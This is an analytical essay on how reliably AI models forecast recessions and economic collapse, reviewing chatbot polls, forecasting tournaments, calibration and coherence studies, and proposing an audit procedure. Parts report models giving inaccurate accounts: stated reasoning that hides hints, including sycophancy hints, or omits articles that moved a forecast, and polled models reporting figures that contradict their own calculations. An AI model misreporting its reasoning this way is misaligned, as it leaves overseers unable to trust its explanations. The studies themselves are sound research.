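These conflicts all involve questions with a single right answer, so they show which source a model follows but not how many percentage points a forecast would move. Someone who wants a model to rely on documents can put a historical table in the prompt with the news, so that the documents include a base rate.

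## Published chatbot answers and scored forecasts

Journalists and banks sometimes ask chatbots about the economy and publish the answers, usually one per chatbot. Nobody scores these answers, but forecasting tournaments score models on hundreds of questions about events a few months away. Those events don't include an economic collapse, so the tournament results are relevant here only if skill at ordinary questions carries over to predicting a collapse.

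### Seven chatbots and a recession

Quartz's *We asked ChatGPT and 6 other AI chatbots* (July 2025) asked each chatbot for "the likelihood that the U.S. economy is heading into a recession" within 6 to 12 months. The prompt told the chatbots to use the latest official data, explain which indicators pointed to weakness or resilience, and compare conditions with those before earlier recessions.

| Chatbot | Chance of a recession |
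|---|---|
| Gemini | 35% |
| Ninja (powered by DeepSeek) | about 35% |
| ChatGPT | about 33% |
| Grok | 20–30% |
| Claude | 15–20% |
| Granite | 15–20% |
| Falcon | no figure |

Moving from 15% to 35% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. Every chatbot got the same question, so the wording can't explain the spread. Some of the spread may come from differences in the data. Granite used the government's first estimate of the fall in first-quarter GDP, 0.3%, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used the revised figure of 0.5%. Falcon had no data from after May.

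However, the facts a chatbot cited did not reliably predict the probability it gave. Granite's answer included the claim that the Federal Reserve was signalling possible rate rises, and Claude's predicted gradual cuts, yet both gave a probability of 15–20%.

The question also doesn't fix the time horizon. At the base rate of about 15% a year, the chance that a recession begins is about 8% over six months and 15% over twelve, so two chatbots could differ by a factor of two just by reading "6 to 12 months" differently. The outcome would be only weak evidence of which forecast was better, since a year without a recession favours 17.5% over 35% by only about 1.3 to 1.

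Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Deutsche Bank asked AI* that the bank's economists ran a more structured version in March 2026. They asked three AI tools how AI would affect American inflation over one year and over five. Each tool had to divide the probability among four outcomes: AI raises inflation, leaves it roughly unchanged, reduces it slightly or reduces it meaningfully. For the one-year horizon, the probability that AI raises inflation was 40% from dbLumina, the bank's own tool, 25% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% from ChatGPT-5.2. All three tools gave a 5% probability to a meaningful reduction and the highest probability to inflation staying roughly unchanged.

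Lichtenberg presents this as a surprise, since many investors expect AI to lower inflation. But the comparison is uneven, because one option covers every rise while falls are split between two. Claude's figures leave 70% for "unchanged" and "slightly reduces" combined. If "slightly reduces" got 30%, for instance, Claude's forecast made a fall more likely than a rise. Only dbLumina's figures rule out that possibility. "Unchanged" was its most likely outcome and so got at least 40%, which leaves at most 15% for a slight fall and 20% for falls of any size.

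The list of options may also have shaped the numbers. People who start by dividing the probability evenly among the options would give a rise 25% under this list, but 33% if the options were just rise, no change and fall. The bank used only one list, so its results don't show whether the tools' answers shift in the same way. Its economists noticed that the probabilities were rather flat and suggested that models trained on economists' writing may reproduce their hedging.

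### Two polls about an AI catastrophe

The AI company Opper hosts polls in which users put a question to dozens of models. Two of these polls concern the chance of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Although they are an illustration rather than an experiment, their questions differ in wording in a way that is relevant here.

One prompt asked for an estimate based on the model's own reasoning, not on figures repeated from other people. The poll's summary for 49 models is a 10% to 20% chance. The other prompt, also answered by 49 models, required a mathematical model built from first principles, with no expert estimates as inputs and no adjustment of the result. Opper reports a median of 21% for this prompt, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 64%. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 10–20% in the first poll to 64% in the second, while Grok 4 went from 10% to 12%.

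The demand for a mathematical model probably widened the spread. Most of the answers multiplied three or four guessed probabilities, such as the chance that AI escapes control. Multiplication magnifies the differences between guesses. Four factors of 0.5 give 6%, four factors of 0.7 give 24%, and four factors of 0.9 give 66%. A request to calculate the chance of an economic collapse from first principles would likely produce the same kind of calculation.

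The calculations aren't reliable either. GPT-5.5 pro reported a chance of 1%, but the formula and inputs in its answer give

10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ × 0.05 × 0.20 × (e⁹ − 1)/0.3 ≈ 0.27

and 1 − e^(−0.27) is about 24%. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and reported 7%. Grok 4 calculated 7.8% and reported 12%, despite the ban on adjusting the result. In the other poll, Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B both cited a survey of AI researchers, although the prompt had told them not to lean on other people's estimates.

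It is tempting to conclude that the second wording raised the numbers. The polls can't show this, because too much else may have changed with it:

- The second prompt added several instructions at once, so any one of them could be responsible.
- Neither prompt set a time limit. Some models answered for the next 30 years and others for a century.
- The two groups of 49 may not contain the same models.
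- One headline figure is a range and the other is a median.
- Each model answered each prompt once.

When Kauk repeated a similar question, answers typically moved by about four percentage points from run to run. DeepSeek's jump is much larger, but answers that multiply several guesses may also vary more between runs. Isolating the effect of wording would require repeated answers from one version of one model, with the same tools and only the wording changed. The Quartz test cannot show this effect because it kept the wording fixed while the model, the data and chance all varied.

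### How models compare with human forecasters

Scored forecasts at least show which forecasters deserve attention. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions in forecasting tournaments.

The newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), sets the combined forecasts of Metaculus's ten professional forecasters against those of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

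An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it couldn't distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

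The July claim relies on a statistical adjustment between people and models that answered different questions, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024. The institute acknowledges this weakness. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same months.

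These results come from whole forecasting systems, not from a chatbot opened in a browser. The leading systems search for news, split a question into parts and combine several models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts ordinary models about six months behind these systems.

Even the simpler bots that Metaculus runs itself get a carefully written prompt. It tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview, gives it a news summary and the exact conditions for a yes, and asks for one scenario that leads to each answer. It also says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but it lowers the probability the model gives for a collapse, and the tournament doesn't show whether it lowers it too much.

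### More capable models, worse tails

A yes-or-no score can miss a serious kind of error. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) compared 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about three months old. The researchers gave each model the start of a series of numbers and asked for five percentiles of its forecast, from the 10th to the 90th. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile only one time in ten.

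One test used 50 simulated epidemics. Each model saw 60 days of accelerating infections, without a label, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In every simulation a public-health measure later slowed the spread, and cases fell. The more capable models, as ranked by an index of general benchmarks, made worse forecasts. Here a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable model always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse:

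| Series | Forecast distance | Rank correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a crash | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| 1,339 measles seasons in American states | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

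The second row shows that the problem arises only when growth accelerates before the crash. More capable models detect the acceleration and extend it, so the upper part of their forecast climbs steeply and ends up far too high when growth stops. The lower part hardly changes with capability.

When the models were told what the numbers represented, the pattern disappeared for Covid-19 cases and house prices. It did not change for hyperinflation, even though the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s might stabilise after a currency reform, but still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

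Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. It amounts to a Brier score added up over every possible threshold, and lower is better.

Scoring at a single threshold can hide a bad forecast. Suppose two models each give a 90% chance that inflation will be 50%, and it turns out to be 50%. One model puts the remaining 10% on inflation of 150%, the other on 10,050%. Both forecasts give a 10% chance that inflation will exceed 100%, so both get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question, but their CRPS values are 1 and 100.

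The same thing happened with real measles data. More capable models did worse by CRPS on forecasts for 16 weeks ahead, with a correlation of −0.40. But when the researchers turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers, more capable models did better at every threshold tested.

The paper's title therefore needs careful reading. In the 16-week measles forecasts, the actual number of cases exceeded the models' 90th percentile about 79% of the time on average, rather than the expected 10%, so most of the upper forecasts were too low. More capable models came closer to 10% but scored worse on CRPS because some of their forecasts were far too high.

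This problem matters less for forecasts of an economic collapse. Whether GDP per head will fall by at least 10% is a threshold question, and the more capable models did better on such questions. Capability also barely affected the lower part of a forecast, where a fall in GDP lies. The risk is greater when someone asks how high inflation or unemployment will go in a crisis, or when a model estimates the chance of a collapse by extrapolating from rising debt.

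The house-price result suggests a different risk. A model that predicts a boom will continue may not account for how the end of the boom would affect the rest of the economy.

Merrill and colleagues chose the housing, hyperinflation and Covid-19 cases because the trend had broken in each, so those cases can't show how often models fail this way in practice. The measles seasons are better evidence of the failure rate because they weren't chosen for their severity. An influenza test found no such pattern. Most of these tests used the models' lowest reasoning settings, but when the researchers let three of the best models reason more on a sample of measles seasons, the long-range results hardly changed.

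### When several models agree

Chatbots that agree on a forecast may be making similar errors, so a user who distrusts one may gain little reassurance from asking three. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The models' errors, measured as the stated probability minus the outcome, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.78 when questions whose answers the models had probably memorised were left out.

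Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster. If k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For three models and 0.77, that is about 1.2. (The paper gives 1.3.) As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so even 49 models would be worth only 1.3. A poll of 49 models would then be little better than a poll of three.

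The correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models are, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, even if they have never read the same article. For a collapse, it matters whether the models deviate from the true probability in the same direction, but nobody can observe the true probability.

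All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. With 568 questions, this is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging the models' forecasts can't remove an error they all share. If current models also overestimate the probability of rare events, five chatbots that all state a 10% chance of collapse could all be far too high. The three tested models are old, though, and had no search tool.

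Models with search tools may also agree because they found the same source. Three of the six figures in the Quartz test were between 33% and 35%, but readers can't tell from the answers alone whether those chatbots relied on the same economists' forecast.

Combining models can help a little. According to Metaculus, the best single bot in spring 2026 trailed professional forecasters by 4.5 points per question, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2, though the difference could be noise. Adding weaker bots made the results worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

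### The same wrong answer twice

A forecast can stay the same from run to run and still be wrong. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example in its blog post *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*. A forecasting agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was asked whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The Council had amended them in February, April, July and September. The agent put the chance at 95%, and did so again in a second run.

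No amendment followed until March 2026. The September package was comprehensive and tied to an October deadline, and once it was in place, there was no more reason for further changes. The agent mentioned the deadline in its notes and wrote that the package might make further action less necessary, but it then dismissed a pause because that would contradict the established pattern.

Well-calibrated 95% forecasts still miss one time in twenty, and FutureSearch found this case by looking through failures, so one miss is weak evidence that the agent is generally overconfident. The second run doesn't make the miss more surprising, because the same model was judging much the same evidence. But the notes show a flaw in the reasoning that a perfectly stable answer would not have revealed.

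A model that states a 2% chance of collapse on every run could be mistakenly treating decades without a collapse as a rule after the conditions behind them have changed. Assuming that a past pattern will continue can also produce false alarms. In October 2025, Argentina's peso lost 6.5% in five days, and an Opus 4.6 agent gave an 85% chance that the official rate would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. An election was six days away. The government won, the peso recovered, and the loss for the period was about 5%.

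FutureSearch claims that agents rely too heavily on past patterns more often than they rely on them too little. The claim is based on one person's reading of cases, not a count, so it justifies reading a model's explanation closely but not adjusting its forecasts by a fixed amount.

### From ordinary questions to a collapse

People already ask unscored questions of systems whose other forecasts have been scored. In Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, a writer and the product director of Metaculus ask the site's Autocast tool about a war between the United States and China, and about AI killing 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool's accuracy on ordinary questions would be a reason to trust those answers if the same skills produced both.

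Scored forecasts are some evidence of how well a model can forecast an economic collapse. A good forecast of a collapse needs a clear definition, a suitable base rate and a sensible adjustment for current conditions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the main advantage of AI systems is that they can support almost every part of a forecast with base rates and detailed analysis. That should help with collapses, because most people have no idea of the base rate. Many of the scored questions are also about the economy, and a system that couldn't forecast next quarter's unemployment would deserve little trust when forecasting the next ten years.

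Economists and superforecasters, like language models, have no useful record of predicting economic collapses. If people and models are equally accurate on questions that can be checked, there is no obvious reason to trust a person's untested estimate over a model's.

The argument against is that collapse questions differ from scored ones, partly in the help forecasters get. About half the questions on the ForecastBench leaderboard come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026, 442 of the forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. A high score on those questions may mostly reflect a system's ability to tell when to leave a good estimate unchanged. A ten-year question about a collapse comes with no such estimate.

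The forecasts also differ in how far ahead they look. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested people. Models may also be less reliable on conditional questions, such as the chance of a collapse if a large bank fails. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its researchers also told the blog that asking a model to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly raises its estimates on every question about AI, with little reasoning about what the view implies. The theory of history that raised Bojic's collapse forecasts may have worked in the same way.

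A good general record can also hide consistent failure on one subject. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. The post treats this forecast as a failure. Forecasters win most tournaments by starting from history and adjusting slightly. This method works badly when the future differs sharply from the past, as it would in a collapse. That does not mean forecasts of collapse are too low, because collapses are rare and a method that stays close to the base rate will be right about them in most years.

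The closest thing to a direct test comes from human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their near-term records give no reason to prefer either estimate.

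Two AI systems with equal forecasting scores could still give very different probabilities of an economic collapse. Scores help to rule out poor forecasters, and a good score is some reason to trust a system's estimate of a recession next year, because that question is close to the ones it has answered before. It is a much weaker reason to choose between 2% and 10% as the chance of a collapse.

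## Tests that tell sensitivity from reasoning

Where forecasting scores can't help, we can still test whether a model's answer changes for good reasons by comparing its answers with one another. These tests don't require waiting for the outcome.

### Measuring a shift as evidence

Percentage points are a poor unit for this. A rise from 3% to 12% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both nine points, but the first takes far stronger evidence. The implied likelihood ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old odds, measures the difference:

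implied likelihood ratio = [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

It is 4.4 for the first rise and 1.4 for the second. The first rise is justified only if the new prompt contains evidence that strong, and a job title or a more dramatic verb is not strong enough.

The arithmetic is simpler with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 3% has log-odds of −3.48 and 12% has −1.99. The difference, 1.48, is the logarithm of 4.4. On this scale, equal steps represent equally strong evidence.

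### The procedure

1. Define the event precisely, for example as a fall in American real GDP per person to at least 10% below its 2026 level by the end of 2031. Ask for one decimal place, because a model that answers in multiples of 5 can't register weak evidence. The step from 5% to 10% already implies a ratio of 2.1.
2. Send the identical prompt at least 20 times, each time in a new conversation with the same model version, settings and tools. Convert the answers to log-odds and calculate their spread. (An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so choose a floor such as 0.1% beforehand.)
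3. Send several paraphrases equally often. They must keep the event, the dates and the evidence. The average should not move.
4. Ask about related events, such as no such fall, the same fall by 2036 and a fall of 20%, and check the answers for coherence.
5. Add a piece of relevant evidence, having first written down the likelihood ratio it deserves. After seeing the answer, it is too easy to find a justification for any number.
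6. Add documents that deserve a ratio of about 1: an unrelated article, a neutral article about the economy, and a second copy of the evidence from step 5.
7. Remove a reason that the model gave for its answer and see whether the number changes.

Eliseev and Seleznev formally describe this kind of test. The researcher samples many forecasts from each of several prompts and compares distributions that should match if the model behaves as expected. Their two fake date tests fit this description, as does a paraphrase test.

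### How much one prompt varies

The first test is to ask the same question again, because a model's forecasts can vary widely even when the wording and data stay the same. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions twice with different random seeds. Its forecasts differed by six percentage points on average, and 12% of its yes-or-no answers flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five samples.

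Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, shows how such a spread can arise. His search agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, made five forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One run stayed at 65% for seven steps, then dropped to 28% in its final answer. The drop came from combining two earlier observations, not from new evidence. Together they suggested that the site used fixed map images that somebody would have to redraw. WorldAtlas did not display the name before the deadline.

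The noise also depends on how the agent is set up. When Murphy had the agent keep a structured summary of the evidence, the typical spread between runs on prediction-market questions fell from 9.4 points to 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose slightly with GPT-5.4. The noise therefore has to be measured separately for each system.

Trying many prompts doesn't separate the effect of wording from sampling noise if each prompt is run only once. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) reports a test of 15 rewordings of a prompt about how traders react to European Central Bank press conferences, with one draw from Gemini 2.5 Flash for each. Sampling noise inflated the apparent effect of the wording, so the paper treats its reliability figures as lower bounds.

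### Does coherence go with accuracy?

If a model states 5% for a collapse and 90% for no collapse, a bettor trading at those prices could pay 5 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the collapse happens and 90 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The bettor would make 5 cents either way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a more refined version of this guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. It counted a violation as serious if it was at least as bad as stating 50% for an event and 60% for its negation.

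Their measure is stricter near the ends of the scale, which suits rare events. By their formula, a model that states 3% for a collapse reaches the same threshold if it states 92.7% for no collapse. The two probabilities then fall 4.3 points short of 100%, instead of ten.

The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then compared each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score on questions from prediction sites and on questions generated from news articles. A positive correlation in this table means that the less coherent forecasters were also less accurate. The examples about economic collapse are illustrations.

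| Check | What it would require for a collapse | Prediction sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(bank crisis) × P(collapse given bank crisis) = P(both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | Collapse and no collapse sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same answer to the same question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A 20% fall is no likelier than a 10% fall | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

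The conditional check did best, and the simplest checks were of little use on the news questions. The combined score was slightly more informative than the error rate on the knowledge test MMLU, whose correlations with the Brier score were 0.55 and 0.38. But there were few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. Because the correlations compare whole forecasters, they can help someone choose a model but can't show that a coherent answer to one question is right.

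They also tried to make GPT-4o mini more coherent by adjusting its forecasts for related questions until no one could guarantee a profit by betting against them. Coherence improved on the checks they had adjusted for, but neither coherence on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved.

Newer models' forecasts are still far from coherent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it questions from May to July 2026, along with their negations and other related questions. The average squared gap between 1 and the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation was 0.047, so a typical gap was about 22 percentage points. The model searched separately for each question, so some of the gap may come from the two answers resting on different articles.

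Making such answers coherent is easy, but it can make an accurate forecast worse. Suppose a model gives a 6% probability of collapse by 2031 and 4% by 2036, which is contradictory because any collapse by 2031 also counts as one by 2036. The two numbers alone don't show which is more accurate, and the smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction changes both to 5%. If 6% was right for 2031, the adjustment makes that forecast wrong and leaves the 2036 forecast too low.

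Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. These are the changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts:

| Method | Brier score | Violations by nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest coherent adjustment | −2.8% | −100% |
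| Untrained model | +4.0% | −100% |

(Negative changes are improvements.)

Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. The explanations evidently contain information about which of two conflicting forecasts deserves more trust.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports more favourable results. In its tests, most models kept their calibration when the prompt changed and recognised that some events exclude or include others. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the less favourable ones. Calibration is an average, so it can stay the same while individual forecasts change. A model can also recognise that one event includes another yet give contradictory forecasts when the questions are asked separately.

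### Evidence that should move the number

For relevant evidence, the expected shift in log odds is the logarithm of the evidence's likelihood ratio. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models follow this rule, using probabilities from the models themselves. In one example, the researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen" as the end of a sentence about a favourite author. They then added the remark that the speaker preferred reading social observers and recorded the probabilities again. In separate runs, they measured the probability the model assigned to that remark when the speaker was an admirer of each author, which gave the expected shift.

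The models' probabilities moved in the expected direction in 64% to 76% of cases, but not far enough. For the best model in the main table, Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters, each increase of 1 in the expected log-odds shift went with an increase of 0.48 in the actual shift. At that rate, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of evidence with a ratio of about 2. The models were small and had not been trained further to act as chatbots. The figures also come from token probabilities, so the probabilities a current chatbot states could behave differently. The larger models in the study came closer to Bayes' rule.

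The right ratio for a news report is harder to determine. When Murphy asked a model directly for the logarithm of the ratio, the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign. Murphy got better results by asking Gemini 3 Flash, in two separate calls, to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would look if the event were going to happen and if it were not. On 80 questions, the best forecasts calculated from these ratings had a Brier score of 0.117, which was better than the starting estimates (0.136) but worse than the agent's ordinary forecasts from the same evidence (0.088).

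Murphy also had to weaken each piece of evidence, because search results overlap. In his best version, he multiplied every log ratio by 0.35. Three reports with a ratio of 4 each would raise a 3% probability to 66% if they were independent, but only to about 12% with that correction. He chose 0.35 because it worked best on those 80 questions, which doesn't show that it would suit news about a collapse.

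Tests should include good news as well as bad, because bad news alone can't show whether a model lowers its forecast when it should. Suppose there is a 10% chance that next month's banking report will be alarming, and an alarming report would raise the probability of a collapse from 3% to 12%. A reassuring report should then lower it to 2%, because 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%. If a model's forecast rises to 12% after the bad report but stays at 3% after the good one, its answers are incoherent, and regular news will push its forecast up over time.

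### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are hypothetical. Each prompt contains the precise question about a 10% fall by the end of 2031 and runs 25 times. The log-odds of the answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.45.

| Prompt | Mean log-odds | As a probability | Implied ratio | Ratio it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | −3.18 | 4.0% | – | – |
| First paraphrase | −3.10 | 4.3% | 1.1 | 1 |
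| Second paraphrase | −3.30 | 3.6% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Opens with "Many people fear an economic collapse" | −2.40 | 8.3% | 2.2 | 1 |
| "You are the chief risk officer of a large bank" | −2.76 | 6.0% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Unrelated article | −3.14 | 4.1% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Neutral article about the economy | −2.95 | 5.0% | 1.3 | 1 |
| Report of a stock-market crash | −2.35 | 8.7% | 2.3 | about 2 |
| Three copies of that report | −1.75 | 14.8% | 4.2 | about 2 |

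The standard error of a difference between two rows is 0.45 × √(2/25), or 0.13. From chance alone, the implied ratio would fall between about 0.78 and 1.28 in 95% of comparisons. The two plain paraphrases and the unrelated article are well within that range, and the neutral article is barely inside it.

One run per prompt would be too few for the audit, because two answers to the same prompt would typically differ by a factor of up to 1.9 in the odds, enough to turn 4% into 7.3%. For an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5, the audit needs about 20 runs per prompt. It needs about 95 for a ratio of 1.2.

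The next step is to compare the variation within and between prompts for the four wordings of the bare question (the first four rows). The variance of their means is 0.164. Sampling noise alone would produce 0.45²/25, or 0.008, so nearly all of the variance comes from the wording. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.156, a standard deviation of about 0.40 between wordings, compared with 0.45 between runs of one wording. In this example, the choice of wording adds almost as much variation as running the model again, and repeating a single prompt would never reveal the variation due to wording.

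The crash report raised the model's forecast by roughly the right amount. Barro's data on crashes and depressions gave a ratio of about 2.1 for five-year windows, under rough assumptions, and the model's answer implies 2.3. Any text about the economy may raise the forecast, and dividing by the effect of the neutral article to allow for this gives 1.8, which is also defensible.

However, the opening sentence about people's fears had nearly the same effect as the crash, even though the auditor wrote it and it contains no news. The model also gave the bank's risk officer a higher answer than chance explains. The two extra copies of the crash report multiplied the odds by another 1.8, when they should have had no effect.

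Suppose the coherence checks give 95.6% for no such fall, 7% for a fall by 2036 and 6% for a fall of at least 20% by 2031. The first two are consistent with the 4% given for a 10% fall. The third is not, because a 20% fall can't be more likely than a 10% fall. The gap is more than three standard errors, so at least one answer is wrong. The next step would be to check how the 20% question describes the event, since a vivid description, perhaps as a depression, could have raised the number.

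The instruction "Ignore your training data" doesn't belong in the table, because nobody can calculate the correct ratio for it without knowing which evidence the model actually ignored.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's explanation of its probability estimate may not mention what changed the number. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and, when the answer changes, checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

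Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions. The share of hints that the models acknowledged, among those that influenced their answers, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9% for hints that played on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. These hints are the most relevant to someone who asks about a collapse in an alarmed tone. Different ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

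A keyword search found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so anyone who reads only the final answer is likely to miss them.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a set of news articles to a small model trained for forecasting, then removed one article and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the old. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning didn't change to reflect it. Across all cases, the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

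When the researchers inserted articles they had made up, the model's explanations concealed the articles' influence much less often, in only 2.9% of cases. An explanation may therefore show the effect of a striking new document more reliably than it shows which of many ordinary documents affected the answer.

A larger model from the same family had mostly settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues forced it to answer immediately, it usually gave the same answer it would have reached after reasoning, and reasoning added a little accuracy. An auditor can copy this test by asking for the probability immediately in half of the runs. If the average is the same in both halves, the explanation may have come after the estimate and contributed little to it.

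Removing a stated reason from the prompt is a more direct test. If the model in the audit calls the crash report its main reason for answering 8.7%, deleting the report should bring the answer back to about 4%. If the answer stays near 8.7% over 25 runs, either the report did not raise it or something else in the prompt implied the same thing. All copies of the report have to be deleted together, since deleting one of three may change nothing. Deleting documents that the explanation doesn't mention could also reveal hidden influences.

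The deletion test only works for reasons in the prompt. If the model's answer cites American debt from its training data instead, there is nothing to delete. A tester can ask for the probability if that debt were half as high, but that is a different question, and the answer shows only the effect the model assigns to debt.

Asking a model beforehand what its forecast will depend on is unreliable. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compared many forecasts of the same event and extracted the cruxes, which are factual questions that the forecasts disagreed on and that could have changed the conclusion. When the question was whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that the airline's cash would be decisive. Cash would be a crux only if the forecasts disagreed about it, as they might about what a rival's recent bankruptcy meant. Across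 basketball games and events from Metaculus, the predicted disagreements matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have.

On the Metaculus events, the predicting model was at a disadvantage because it saw only the question, while the forecasters could search the web. For the basketball games, it had the same reports as the forecasters and still failed. A single finished forecast was a better source, but many of the disagreements did not show up in it.

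Comparing the audit's highest answers with its lowest is therefore a sensible way to choose which reasons to remove. But this comparison misses any assumption that every run shares. If all the runs assume that the Federal Reserve will rescue the banks, for example, that assumption could be lowering every answer.

### Coherent answers that are wrong, and answers that never move

As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase and negation checks. It fails the conditional check, because its answers imply that the probability of both events happening is 50% of 50%, or 25%, yet it answers 50% to that question too. A less crude forecaster could pass all the checks and still be wrong. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the untrained model made the forecasts perfectly coherent but less accurate.

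The hypothetical audit has the same weakness. Even if the model's 4% were stable and coherent, it would be far below the 17% probability that Barro and Ursúa's yearly rate implies over five years. There may be good reasons for a lower estimate for the United States, but none of the seven steps tests them. The steps test how the answer changes, so the starting level has to be justified separately, using base rates.

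The tests may also reward a model for never changing its answer. A program that always printed 4% for this question would be steady under repetition, paraphrase, roles and duplicate articles. Only relevant evidence would expose it, so an audit without step 5 is incomplete. In the example, the crash report moved the log-odds by 0.83 and the sentence about people's fears moved them by 0.78. An audit should report these figures together, because a model that looks responsive to news may be just as responsive to tone.

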